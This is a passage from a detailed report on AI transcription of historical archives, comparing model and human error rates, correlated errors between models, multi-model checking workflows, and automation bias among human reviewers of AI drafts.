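On a 200-word page, Gemini 3 Pro got about nine words wrong by the strict score and between two and three by the modified one. Humphries puts the character error rate of Transkribus, a specialised program for reading handwriting, at about 8% on English documents, or 3% after a user trains it on dozens of sample pages.

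Humphries also compares the model with professional typists, who had an average CER of 0.95% in a study from the 1980s. They were copying typed text, so their error rate on handwriting would presumably have been higher. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro is at least close to a good human copyist on documents like these, at a cost of about one US cent a page.

The test is a year old, and each recent version of Gemini had cut errors by around 65%, so current models probably do better, though results also depend on the settings. Gemini and its rivals transcribed best when Humphries set "thinking" as low as possible. At the high setting, Gemini was much less accurate, perhaps because it changed readings that had been right the first time.

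These error rates may be too optimistic for an index. A census index, unlike a letter, is almost entirely names, ages and places. Names and numbers accounted for 6% of Gemini's errors. If that is 6% of the wrong words under the strict score, it comes to about 27 wrong names and numbers in 10,000 words. If 1,000 of those words were names and numbers, Gemini got 2.7% of them wrong, and if only 500 were, it got more than 5% wrong.

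Gemini's errors are also less likely than a human typist's to look like errors. Humphries found that 61% of them replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as a modern spelling. Missouri's volunteers did the same when they changed Annettie to Annette. But human typists also hit wrong keys, and the results often look odd, as "Nekvub Hewek" did. Gemini never introduced a misspelling.

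There is much less evidence for harder handwriting and other languages. One of Humphries's readers found that Gemini did extremely well with clear French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and suspected that the difficulty of the handwriting mattered more than the language. Another reported that Gemini sometimes skipped whole lines, which Humphries had not seen. In Yi's test on old French medical directories, the better of two models still got about 4.4% of fields wrong. All this is little evidence of how well models would read Khmer registers, for which FamilySearch has the fewest people to check the results.

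### Two editions of a medical directory

In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) compared machines with double keying in a much larger test. They used the 1912 and 1921 editions of a national register of physicians, which have roughly 140,000 and 150,000 entries. The directory is printed, so its letters are easier to read than those in a census, but its layout is harder. A typical entry packs a physician's name, year of birth, medical school, years of graduation and licensing, and address into a string of abbreviations, and the entries run down narrow columns under the names of towns.

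In 2022, two data-entry workers independently keyed both editions, and a checker reconciled their versions. Dahl and colleagues compared this transcription with the output of five automated workflows. Most of the workflows start with optical character recognition (OCR), in which software converts page images into text.

The first workflow used Google's gemini-2.0-flash, a model that accepts both images and text, to find the towns and physicians' names in the OCR text and extract the other details from the page image. It then joined the two sets of results. The second was a parser, which split the OCR text into fields by fixed rules. AI coding agents helped write the rules, but the finished script doesn't use AI. The third gave the same OCR text to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model that anyone can download and run. The fourth kept that model but replaced the commercial OCR with Chandra, an open-source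 program. The fifth combined the results of gemini-2.0-flash and the parser field by field.

In the table, recall is the share of manually transcribed entries that a workflow also found, and precision is the share of the workflow's entries that matched one in the manual transcription.

| Workflow | Precision, 1912 | Recall, 1912 | Precision, 1921 | Recall, 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.0-flash | 94.89% | 94.42% | 94.11% | 94.13% |
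| Parser | 97.54% | 97.36% | 96.72% | 97.45% |
| DeepSeek, commercial OCR | 97.73% | 95.87% | 96.06% | 95.09% |
| DeepSeek, open-source OCR | 96.49% | 93.58% | 94.92% | 92.73% |
| Combined | 97.72% | 97.80% | 98.04% | 98.28% |

The parser's rules suited a directory with fixed abbreviations, which helps explain its slightly surprising success. The model it beat was also old, and Google shut it down on 1 June 2026. Combining the two helped because they sometimes missed different entries. For 1921, the parser alone failed to match 3,169 entries in the manual transcription, compared with 2,135 for the combined version.

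Entries matched only if they had the same page and exactly the same spelling of the name. If the manual transcription had Broyle and the software had Boyle, the physician would usually count as two errors by the software, a missing entry and an extra one. Matching entries could still differ in other fields. In the combined version for 1921, precision and recall were between about 96% and 98% for the years and the medical school.

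The combined version's score on counties for 1921 rose from about 91% to about 97% after the researchers applied a cleaning rule. They had chosen that rule by comparing its results with the manual transcription, which was also the standard for scoring, so the higher score partly reflects fitting the output to that standard. The original 91% may be a better guide to what another archive could expect without a manual transcription to tune against.

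### Why 98% agreement is not 98% accuracy

Dahl and colleagues are careful to call all these figures agreement, because nobody knows how many errors the manual transcription contains. For entries that are present in both versions, they give a simple formula. If the errors are independent and the two sides never make the same mistake, then:

agreement = (1 − machine's error rate) × (1 − manual transcription's error rate)

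If the machine and manual transcriptions agree 98% of the time, the machine could be wrong 2% of the time while the manual transcription is perfect. It is equally possible that each is wrong 1% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.98), or that the people made all the mistakes.

The workers may well have made a good share of these errors, because they worked from poorer scans than the software did. The main comparison leaves out pages so bad that the workers could not transcribe part of the text. On the remaining 1912 pages, the combined version's recall was 98.76% where the workers had marked fewer than 5% of entries as uncertain, and 83.83% where they had marked more. Some of that gap is an artefact of the matching, because no workflow could match a name in which a worker had typed a question mark, even if the software had read the name perfectly.

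Shared errors have the opposite effect on the figure because they count as agreement. A physician missing from both versions does not appear in the figures. The workflows also share errors with each other, since four of the five used the same commercial OCR text. Dahl and colleagues plan to settle the disagreements against the page images and build a verified sample, which is the only way to find out how accurate either version is.

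The difference in price is much clearer. Manual transcription cost €14.70 a page, while the OCR and gemini-2.0-flash cost about €0.03. For both editions, the totals were roughly €33,000 and €75. The €75 excludes the researchers' time, software development and any human review, which could easily cost more than that. But a project could spend thousands of euros on checking and still pay less than it would for double keying.

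### One wrong heading

The medical directory gives a physician's town only in a heading, which may be further up the column, in another column or on an earlier page. On one page for Kansas, some physicians are listed under Chetopa. If the software missed that heading, it would assign all of them to the previous town in the list, even if it read every letter of their entries correctly.

The results for towns suggest that such problems were common in the weaker workflows. For 1921, gemini-2.0-flash matched 116,883 physicians by name, but gave the same town as the manual transcription for only 106,196 of them. The other 10,000 or more, about 9%, had a different town or none, compared with about 1.5% for the parser. Misread headings do not explain every case, since gemini-2.0-flash's workflow could also go wrong when it joined the towns to the physicians' details.

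Census pages have a similar weakness. One of Akenhead's slides shows a line with a dash where the surname should be, followed by "Barbara" and "wife". The surname has to come from a line above, so if the software misreads the head of the household's surname as Boyle, it may record his wife and children as Boyle too.

Errors like these change how an archive should count mistakes and check for them. If fifty physicians are listed under one wrong heading, a historian mapping doctors has fifty errors, but a single correction would fix them all. Reviewing one name at a time would not reveal the problem, because each name would match the image. A reviewer would also have to check the heading, which people who keyed the whole page had to read anyway.

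## Can two AI models take the place of two independent volunteers?

For about a cent a page, an archive can have two or three AI models transcribe each page separately and ask a person to check only where the transcriptions differ. On English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, this catches about three-quarters of the first model's errors. The rest go unnoticed because all the models make the same mistake, which happens far more often than it would if their errors were independent.

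### Where three models disagree

Humphries (2026), in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, reused the documents from the earlier test of Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had got 139 of their 10,060 words wrong, not counting differences in capitals and punctuation. Humphries ran the same images through Gemini 3.5 Flash, also from Google, and Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic. Software flagged every word on which either model differed from Gemini 3 Pro.

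This produced 374 flags. Checking them against the images showed that 106 marked real errors, which was 76% of all the errors, and that Gemini 3 Pro had been right in most of the other cases. The checker had to look at only about 4% of the text. At five seconds a flag, 50 documents take roughly half an hour. The word error rate fell from 1.33% to 0.33%, or about one wrong word every two pages. Under the strict score, which also counts punctuation and capitals, it fell only from 4.42% to 3.53%.

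On the remaining 33 errors, all three models gave the same wrong reading. In about a third, the models modernised or corrected the spelling, such as giving "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Another third were mostly page numbers and words on damaged paper, where the models often differed from the truth set only in how they marked missing letters. The rest included three misread dates or numbers.

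Humphries considers these errors insignificant, and they probably are for someone reading a letter. They would matter more in an index, because a model that changes "Mooss" to "Moose" might also change an unusual surname to a common one. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which tested models on historical Uruguayan documents, reports that names and dates are especially prone to such errors.

Humphries also counted how many errors each combination of models would have caught.

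| Compared with Gemini 3 Pro | Words flagged | Errors caught, out of 139 | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 211 | 74 (53%) | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 280 | 89 (64%) | 32% |
| Both | 374 | 106 (76%) | 28% |
| Both, plus OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | About 800 | About 121 (87%) | About 15% |

The fourth model, GPT-5.5, exposed few extra errors for the amount of checking it added. With two comparison models, the checker looked at about 3.5 flags for each error found. Adding GPT-5.5 exposed 15 more errors, but the checker had to look at nearly 30 more flags for each of them.

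Flash transcribes these documents more accurately than Opus, but it caught fewer of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, probably because two models from the same company share more of them. Flash gets about 2.6% of the words wrong. If its errors were independent of Gemini 3 Pro's, it would have misread about four of the 139 words that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong, and would seldom have given the same wrong reading. It gave the same wrong reading on 65. By the formula for joint errors, the two models' errors have a correlation of at least 0.33.

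A test on Manchu, the language of China's last imperial dynasty, had much the same result. In *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026), three recognition programs read 753 words and made 28, 32 and 34 errors. All three got seven of the same words wrong, and on six of those they gave the same wrong reading. If their errors had been independent, there would probably have been no word that all three got wrong. A person who checked the 67 words on which the programs disagreed would catch 22 of the best program's 28 errors, or 79%.

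Some archives will struggle to find a good second model. One of Humphries's readers, who works on Polish handwriting, found that no other company's model could match Gemini, so had to compare two versions of Gemini. Models also change quickly. Google has withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made more errors on Humphries's documents (a word error rate of 1.91%), so an archive would need to repeat this kind of test whenever it switched models.

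### Asking one model to correct another

An archive could try to replace the human checker with a second model that corrects the first model's transcription. This is sequential review with a machine as the reviewer, and it used to work well. According to *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025), Humphries and colleagues reported in 2024 that models had character error rates of about 5–7% on old English manuscripts, and that having a language model correct the transcriptions reduced this to 1.8%. With the latest models, however, Humphries finds that the corrector tends to introduce as many errors as it removes.

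This can happen even if the corrector is no less accurate than before. Suppose a corrector fixes 70% of wrong words and spoils 1% of right ones. In a rough draft with 1,500 errors in 10,000 words, it removes 1,050 errors and adds 85. In Gemini 3 Pro's transcription, with 139 errors in 10,060 words, it removes about 97 and adds about 99. FamilySearch had the same problem with its best indexers, whose work an arbitrator could easily make worse.

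Correction can still help when the first reader is weak. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), a model for reading medieval court rolls got 24 of 161 words wrong in a difficult case from outside its period. Gemini's corrections reduced this to 10. But the project's medievalists warn that the corrected version might mislead researchers where the original would not. A historian who sees a garbled word knows to check the image, but is less likely to check it if the wrong word makes sense.

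Merging two transcriptions automatically has a similar drawback, because it can hide where they disagreed. *Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow* describes a historian who has Gemini and Claude read fourteenth-century registers from the Archive of the Crown of Aragon in parallel, then merges their readings into one text. A 300-page register takes about 12 hours and costs about $75. The result is good enough for searching but not for citation, and the dates are inconsistent. Marking the disagreements in the merged text would add almost nothing to the cost and would show historians which dates to check first.

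### Two pairs of models and a reviewer

Humphries's checker, like a FamilySearch arbitrator, makes the final decision. Yi's method, Double Triangle, adds a check on the person in that role. It is named for its two teams, each made up of two models and a person, whom Yi calls a jury.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL transcribe the same page separately. If they agree on a field, the method accepts their reading.
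2. If they differ, the first jury looks at the image and both readings, and decides.
3. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 transcribe the page too, and a second jury settles their differences.
4. Software compares the two teams' finished versions. It accepts the fields that match and sends the rest to a final reviewer.

Yi tested this on one page from the 1887 edition of the *Guides Rosenwald*, the French medical directories. The page lists 76 doctors in about 380 fields. Two people had already transcribed it without AI, and their reconciled version served as the truth set.

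| Stage | Word error rate before | Word error rate after | Fields a person dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jury (Claude and Qwen) | 8.7% and 4.4% | 3.0% | 70 (18.4%) |
| Second jury (Llama and Grok) | 6.9% and 14.1% | 0.8% | 100 (26.3%) |
| Final reviewer | 3.0% and 0.8% | 0.3% | 16 (4.2%) |

The first jury was fluent in French and the second had only an intermediate level, but the second jury's version was more accurate. The first jury had accidentally left one doctor's entire entry blank, and its version had a character error rate of 1.8%, slightly worse than the 1.4% for Qwen's transcription alone. A single team would have published the blank entry, but the final comparison exposed it.

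Two errors survived to the end.

| Stage | Douvillé, with an accent printed as a faint dot | Taibout, with a hyphen after "Tai" at a line break |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Left out the whole entry | Taitbout |
| Qwen | Douville | Taitbout |
| First jury | Left the entry blank by accident | Did not see it, because the models agreed |
| Llama | Douville | Taitbout |
| Grok | Douville | Taihout |
| Second jury | Did not see it, because the models agreed | Chose Taitbout |
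| Final reviewer | Accepted Douville over the blank | Did not see it, because the teams agreed |

The entry for Douvillé did reach the final reviewer, but the only choices were a wrong name or no name. To find the right name, the reviewer would have had to study the image closely enough to tell a faint accent from a speck of dirt.

Yi calls Taibout a surname and thinks the models misread the hyphen as a faded letter. But the word appears in an address given by a doctor named Dubuc, and Paris has a rue Taitbout. The models may have replaced an odd spelling with a familiar street name, and the jury may have done the same. That change would be an error in a faithful transcription, though a historian looking for Dubuc's surgery might prefer the corrected name.

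Yi calculates an upper limit on the final error rate by multiplying the four models' error rates, and gets about four wrong fields in 100,000. The test found two in 380, about 140 times that rate. The formula assumes that the models' errors are independent and that people always settle disagreements correctly, but the table shows that neither assumption held. Yi also uses word error rates where the formula needs field error rates. Claude and Qwen disagreed on 18.4% of fields. At least one of them was wrong each time, so their field error rates add up to at least 18.4%, but their word error rates add up to only 13.1%.

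One page is also too little to establish such a low error rate. With two errors in 380 fields, the true rate could be from about 0.06% to 1.9%. The final reviewer was the same person as the second jury, which weakens the last comparison. Yi argues that a separate reviewer would do better, so the test probably overstates the method's errors. That may be right for this page, but pages with worse printing could easily produce more errors.

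Yi then used the method on 105 pages from editions published between 1887 and 1906. Removing advertisements and splitting the pages left 210 columns of text, and the two pairs of models agreed on 79.7% and 75.1% of the fields. Yi kept only 60 columns, leaving out those with too many disagreements or an unusually complex layout. The pairs agreed on 87.6% and 85.6% of the fields in those 60 columns.

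The 60 columns contain 13,595 fields. The juries dealt with 1,601 and 1,857 disagreements, and the final reviewer corrected 991 fields. In total, people made about 4,450 decisions, whereas two volunteers keying every field would have made more than 27,000 entries. A spot check of 60 fields on which the models had agreed found no errors.

The saving in labour is impressive but would be smaller on the full sample. Yi was building a test set and could drop 150 of 210 columns, while an archive publishing a directory has to transcribe the hard columns too. On the full sample, the juries would have had to settle between a fifth and a quarter of the fields.

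### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

The cheapest second reader is the same model run again, but it can repeat its own mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from various models on difficult science and mathematics questions. In one set of results on the science questions, the models' answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

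Models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On the first set, which 71 models had answered, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, with 349 models and usually ten choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

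Models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, and so were pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore not make comparison safer. The reason accurate models share errors is less clear. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may choose the same near misses. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

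Two wrong answers are less likely to match on a surname than on a multiple-choice question, but the Manchu programs still gave the same wrong reading for six of the seven words they all misread.

A medical test comes closer to archive indexing. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which separately extracted 384 facts from eight papers about children's knee surgery. Two medical students had extracted the same facts independently, and a surgical resident had checked their agreed version. GPT-5.2 was wrong or incomplete on 56 facts and Gemini on 58. Both models were wrong or incomplete on 45 of the same facts, compared with about eight or nine if their errors had been independent.

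Vivekanantha and colleagues report that at least one model was fully right on 95.1% of fields, but their own breakdown adds up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%. On the other 45 fields, a person choosing between the two models' answers would have no fully right answer to pick. Most of these 45 were incomplete answers, such as an average without its range. Both models had the same instructions, which may have led them to leave out the same details, much as Missouri's web form could lead several volunteers into the same mistake.

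Adding more models gives diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

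Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose models from different families, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They asked 15 models whether various claims were true, and read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

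The lower correlation helped so little because these models were often wrong. About half of their shared errors would have occurred even if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different families reduced only the other half, by about a fifth. The shared error rate varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a pair is better than relying on the companies' names.

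Model families may matter more for transcription, where models are more accurate. If Gemini 3 Pro's and Flash's errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong on fewer than four words in 10,000, so nearly all of their 65 shared errors came from correlation. Replacing Flash with Claude Opus cut shared errors to 50, even though Opus is less accurate than Flash. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that an archive choosing between two equally good models to pair with its first should pick the one from a different company.

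### What contradictions can expose

Gorbett and colleagues also gave both models each claim and its opposite, as in the earlier example of 61 and 72. At least one claim in each pair must be false, so the models accept the same false claim at least as often as both accept the two claims in a pair.

Contradictions in the models' written answers revealed between 71% and 98% of the shared errors, depending on the questions. Much of this was due to the models' tendency to say yes to almost everything. After the researchers adjusted for that, the range was 30% to 78%.

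The check still misses consistent mistakes. If two models misread Broyle as Boyle, both will accept Boyle as the surname and reject anything else, just as they would if the census taker had written Boyle.

The check can also give false reassurance about better models. Probes trained on both versions of each claim seldom gave contradictory answers, but many of the errors they still shared were consistent across the two versions. A fall in contradictions may therefore mean only that the models have become more consistent.

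The paired claims must also be exact opposites. "The surname is Boyle" and "the surname is Broyle" would not work, because the name could be Bayle, and a model that rejected both would be right.

### Who should be the second reader?

A different kind of program might catch the modernised spellings that Humphries's three models all missed. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen, a general-purpose model that handles images and text, with TrOCR, a program designed only to read text. They tested both on about 10,000 lines of English print from the early eighteenth century onward. Qwen was more accurate, with a word error rate of 2.5% against TrOCR's 3.9%, but it sometimes changed "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ". TrOCR's errors more often came from the shapes of the letters. For example, it read "fummoned" ("summoned" with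 the old long s) as "fummened".

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When individual characters on the page were altered, all five general-purpose models tested strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional program. A traditional program is therefore more likely to keep "Mooss" as written, and the mismatch with the other models' "Moose" would alert a checker.

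Neither experiment measured how often the two kinds of program make the same mistake, so we can only guess at the benefit of pairing them. The extra checking is easier to estimate. Humphries puts the word error rate of Transkribus, the specialised handwriting program, at around 20% before a user trains it. Comparing its output with Gemini's would flag roughly 2,000 words in 10,000, over five times as many as the two other models did. An archive could keep the checking manageable by comparing only surnames, or by first training Transkribus on the archive's own documents.

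A person who keys the record without seeing the machine's version may skip lines or misplace their hands on the keyboard, but a machine will seldom make the same mistake in the same place. Zhou and Snyder (2026), in *TableVision*, had two student typists key old election returns without seeing any machine output, and compared four of the pages with the output of Amazon Textract, a commercial program. One typist put 72 of the 1,356 figures in the wrong place, usually one row up or down. Textract got only one figure wrong, so comparing the two versions would have exposed nearly all of that typist's errors.

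The other typist made two errors, one of which was also Textract's only error. Both read a "42" as "12" because the printer's type had broken. The column's printed total exposed the mistake because it was correct only with 42. Zhou and Snyder withhold any column that does not add up exactly unless two readers have confirmed every figure in it. Of the 934 sums from accepted columns that they could compare with official returns, 933 matched.

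An exact total catches any single misread figure, whereas the rounded monthly means in the Ben Nevis weather tables can miss small errors. The total misses two errors that cancel out and figures in the wrong rows. Six of the first typist's misplaced figures were in a column that still added up. For lists of votes or prices, an exact total is probably a better second check than another model, and it takes almost no work.

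Other fields also offer some evidence that people and models make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared the most common answer of three people with the answers of AI models on questions about AI safety. The people's answer was right 62.5% of the time and the main model's 65.3%. The people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. At least one answer was right on 78–79% of questions when the people were paired with a model, and on 75% when the two models were paired.

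That is an improvement of only three or four percentage points, and it took three people per question. If their errors had been independent, the people and the model would both have been wrong on about 13% of questions, but they were both wrong on 21–22%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and models also make related errors when forecasting events. The paper tested instructions telling models to predict and correct human mistakes, to argue the opposite case or to rely on different information, but none worked reliably.

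Some researchers already use a person and a program as their two readers. For *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, a review of 130 psychology studies, two people independently extracted the data from 67 studies. For the other 63, the second reader was Elicit, a commercial AI tool. Using Elicit saved about 32 to 63 hours of work, at 30 to 60 minutes per study.

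The review also changed who settled disagreements. Two people whose answers differed discussed them until they agreed, but when a person's answer differed from Elicit's, that person decided which was right and consulted the group only if they could not resolve it. People who judge their own work may be too quick to favor it, so a project with enough staff should give those decisions to someone else.

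| Second reader | Errors it is likely to expose | Errors it is likely to share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again | Occasional slips | Most consistent misreadings | Pennies a page |
| A model from another company | About 64% of the first model's errors in Humphries's test | Modernised spellings; unclear writing | Pennies a page, plus a person's time on about 3% of words |
| A traditional text-reading program | Modernised spellings, probably | Damaged or ambiguous letters | Many more false alarms |
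| A person working blind | Modernised spellings, if the person types what is there; skipped rows | Damaged or ambiguous letters; "corrections" of unusual names | A full keying, plus arbitration |
| A printed total | Any single wrong figure | Does not apply; misses swapped rows and errors that cancel out | Almost nothing, where totals exist |

For most fields in a large English-language index, a model from another company is probably the best second reader, because it exposes most of the errors for very little work. People's time should be saved for the most important fields, as Brumfield and Dougan suggested for double keying, starting with surnames. The volunteer should type the surnames before seeing the models' readings.

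## Do people notice the errors in a machine's draft?

A volunteer who keys a surname has to work out each letter from the image. In Get Involved, a volunteer sees the software's reading next to the image and only has to decide whether the two match. This is much quicker, but it can make an error harder to see. Someone who has just read "Boyle" on the screen may mistake a faint "r" in the image for a mark on the paper.

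Anchoring is relying too heavily on the first answer one sees. Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong answer when one's own reading would have shown the error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research.

Reviewers also have an incentive to accept the draft, because approving a name takes a moment, while correcting it means working out the right name and typing it. Errors in a good draft are also rare enough that a reviewer could easily stop looking closely. Gemini 3 Pro got about one word in 75 wrong on Humphries's documents, so a reviewer would approve dozens of correct words between errors.

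Not every missed error is due to automation bias, though. A volunteer who cannot read the census taker's handwriting would miss the error in "Boyle" with or without a draft. Hiding the draft will not help that volunteer, but it may help one who could have read the name and was swayed by the draft. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need to compare people who see a draft with people who work without one.

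### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment on what makes reviewers more or less careful. They had 2,784 online workers in the United States check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company's report and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, such as the company's indirect emissions for 2020, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. Beck and colleagues had in fact written the AI's suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables.

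Each worker checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Of the other seven, four were wrong and three were correct, and only these seven counted towards the results. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest could just reject it. Half could also earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

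The workers judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly, which is not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting all seven without looking.

Workers who had to enter a correct figure rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

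Beck and colleagues worry that reviewers miss more errors when they have to type a better reading, but an archive might benefit from this requirement. More than half of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, so rejecting many of them was useful. But in a good draft, human reviewers could add as many errors as they remove, as AI correctors do, and the requirement may discourage needless changes.

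The same caution applies to the experiment's finding about attitudes to AI. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who liked AI more missed more of the wrong figures. The sceptics rejected more right figures, but they were more accurate overall. This was still true after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, and so may miss errors when they check their own systems. But sceptics might not be more accurate if only one suggestion in fifty were wrong.

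Beck and colleagues expected first impressions of the AI to last, but workers who first saw three wrong figures in a row were not clearly better at catching later errors than workers who first saw three right ones. They may have judged each table afresh, or arrived with opinions of AI that three examples could not change. The bonus had no clear effect either. The task took only about nine minutes, so it is weak evidence of how well a volunteer would catch an error after approving correct names all evening.

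The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke a rule shown on the screen, such as that a figure must cover the whole company. In one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the accounting rules, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

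These last results look more like a lack of knowledge than automation bias. The experiment cannot show which it was, because every worker saw suggestions. Archive reviewers probably have similar trouble with rules. They may notice a wrong digit in an age but miss a maiden name in the wrong place, as with Nancy Fisher.

Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, so checking how long they took would not have exposed the careless answers.

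### How far a draft changes people's answers

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include people who worked without a draft. In the study, 410 online workers labelled excerpts from community discussions. The main test used 200 excerpts from New York conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination, and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels chosen by the AI model GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

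| How many of the five people chose the label | Share of GPT-4's labels, people without suggestions | Share of GPT-4's labels, people with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's labels that a majority accepted. Telling people the labels came from an AI did not prevent this. All five people agreed most often when the labels were already highlighted.

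These labels often have no single right answer, so the workers were not necessarily accepting errors. GPT-4's suggestions may sometimes have included a theme they had overlooked. The effect may also be weaker for surnames, which are usually either right or wrong. But a smudged surname is almost as open to interpretation as these excerpts were, so an indexer could easily accept the draft's reading.

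As with the anti-slavery letters, agreement among people who have all seen the same draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is right.

The experiment also shows how a draft can bias a truth set. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 labels against each group's majority labels, using a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the group that had worked without suggestions and 0.79 against the group that had seen its labels as a plain list. An archive that makes its truth set by having volunteers correct the software's transcription will probably overstate the software's accuracy in the same way.

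Suggestions can also change the conclusions drawn from the labels. Without suggestions, the majority found that speakers in four of the 200 excerpts had based their vaccine decisions on data, but with a plain list of suggestions, the number rose to 19.

The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the labels were. But they felt more confident in their answers with the labels.

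### Physicians and AI-drafted messages

Physicians have more at stake than online workers when they check a reply to a patient. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave physicians AI-drafted replies with planted errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that most of them missed critical mistakes.

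*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that people caught only about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and a similar share of the omissions.

Adding reviewers would help only slowly at these rates. Even if three physicians missed errors independently, all three would miss about 30% of them.

Clinicians seem more cautious in everyday work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots they rarely used AI drafts and nearly always edited the ones they sent. Those edits don't show that they caught the errors. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and a physician can shorten a draft without noticing an error in what remains.

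### What the draft leaves out

Biro's physicians did not find omissions harder to notice than other errors, even though an omission leaves no wrong word in the draft to catch the eye. AI reviewers do find them harder. Fox and colleagues studied AI judges, models that check another program's note on a medical consultation against the transcript. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

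Fox and colleagues started with notes they had checked against the transcripts, then made flawed copies by removing one fact from some and adding or altering one in others. They tested eight versions of a judge on 495 pairs, each with a flawed note and a clean one, and counted how often it rated the flawed note lower. A tie counted as half, so guessing would score 50%. The versions scored 79% to 94% on pairs with an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% on pairs with a missing fact.

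A hospital checking a new note has no clean copy to compare it with, so the judge has to decide from the transcript and that note alone.

| AI judge's method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes or no to whether the note is accurate and complete (eight tries combined) | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Gives a score for accuracy and completeness (eight tries combined) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
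| Lists the transcript's facts without seeing the note, then looks for each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists the facts and looks for them in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two methods hardly distinguish a flawed note from a complete one. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and having software improve the prompt did not fix this. Listing the facts did help, probably because "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?" gives a model something specific to look for and "Is anything missing?" does not.

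Even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. Both methods that list facts also did poorly when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps cost about 45 cents a note, compared with about five cents for the single prompt, but they identified the missing fact and raised fewer false alarms.

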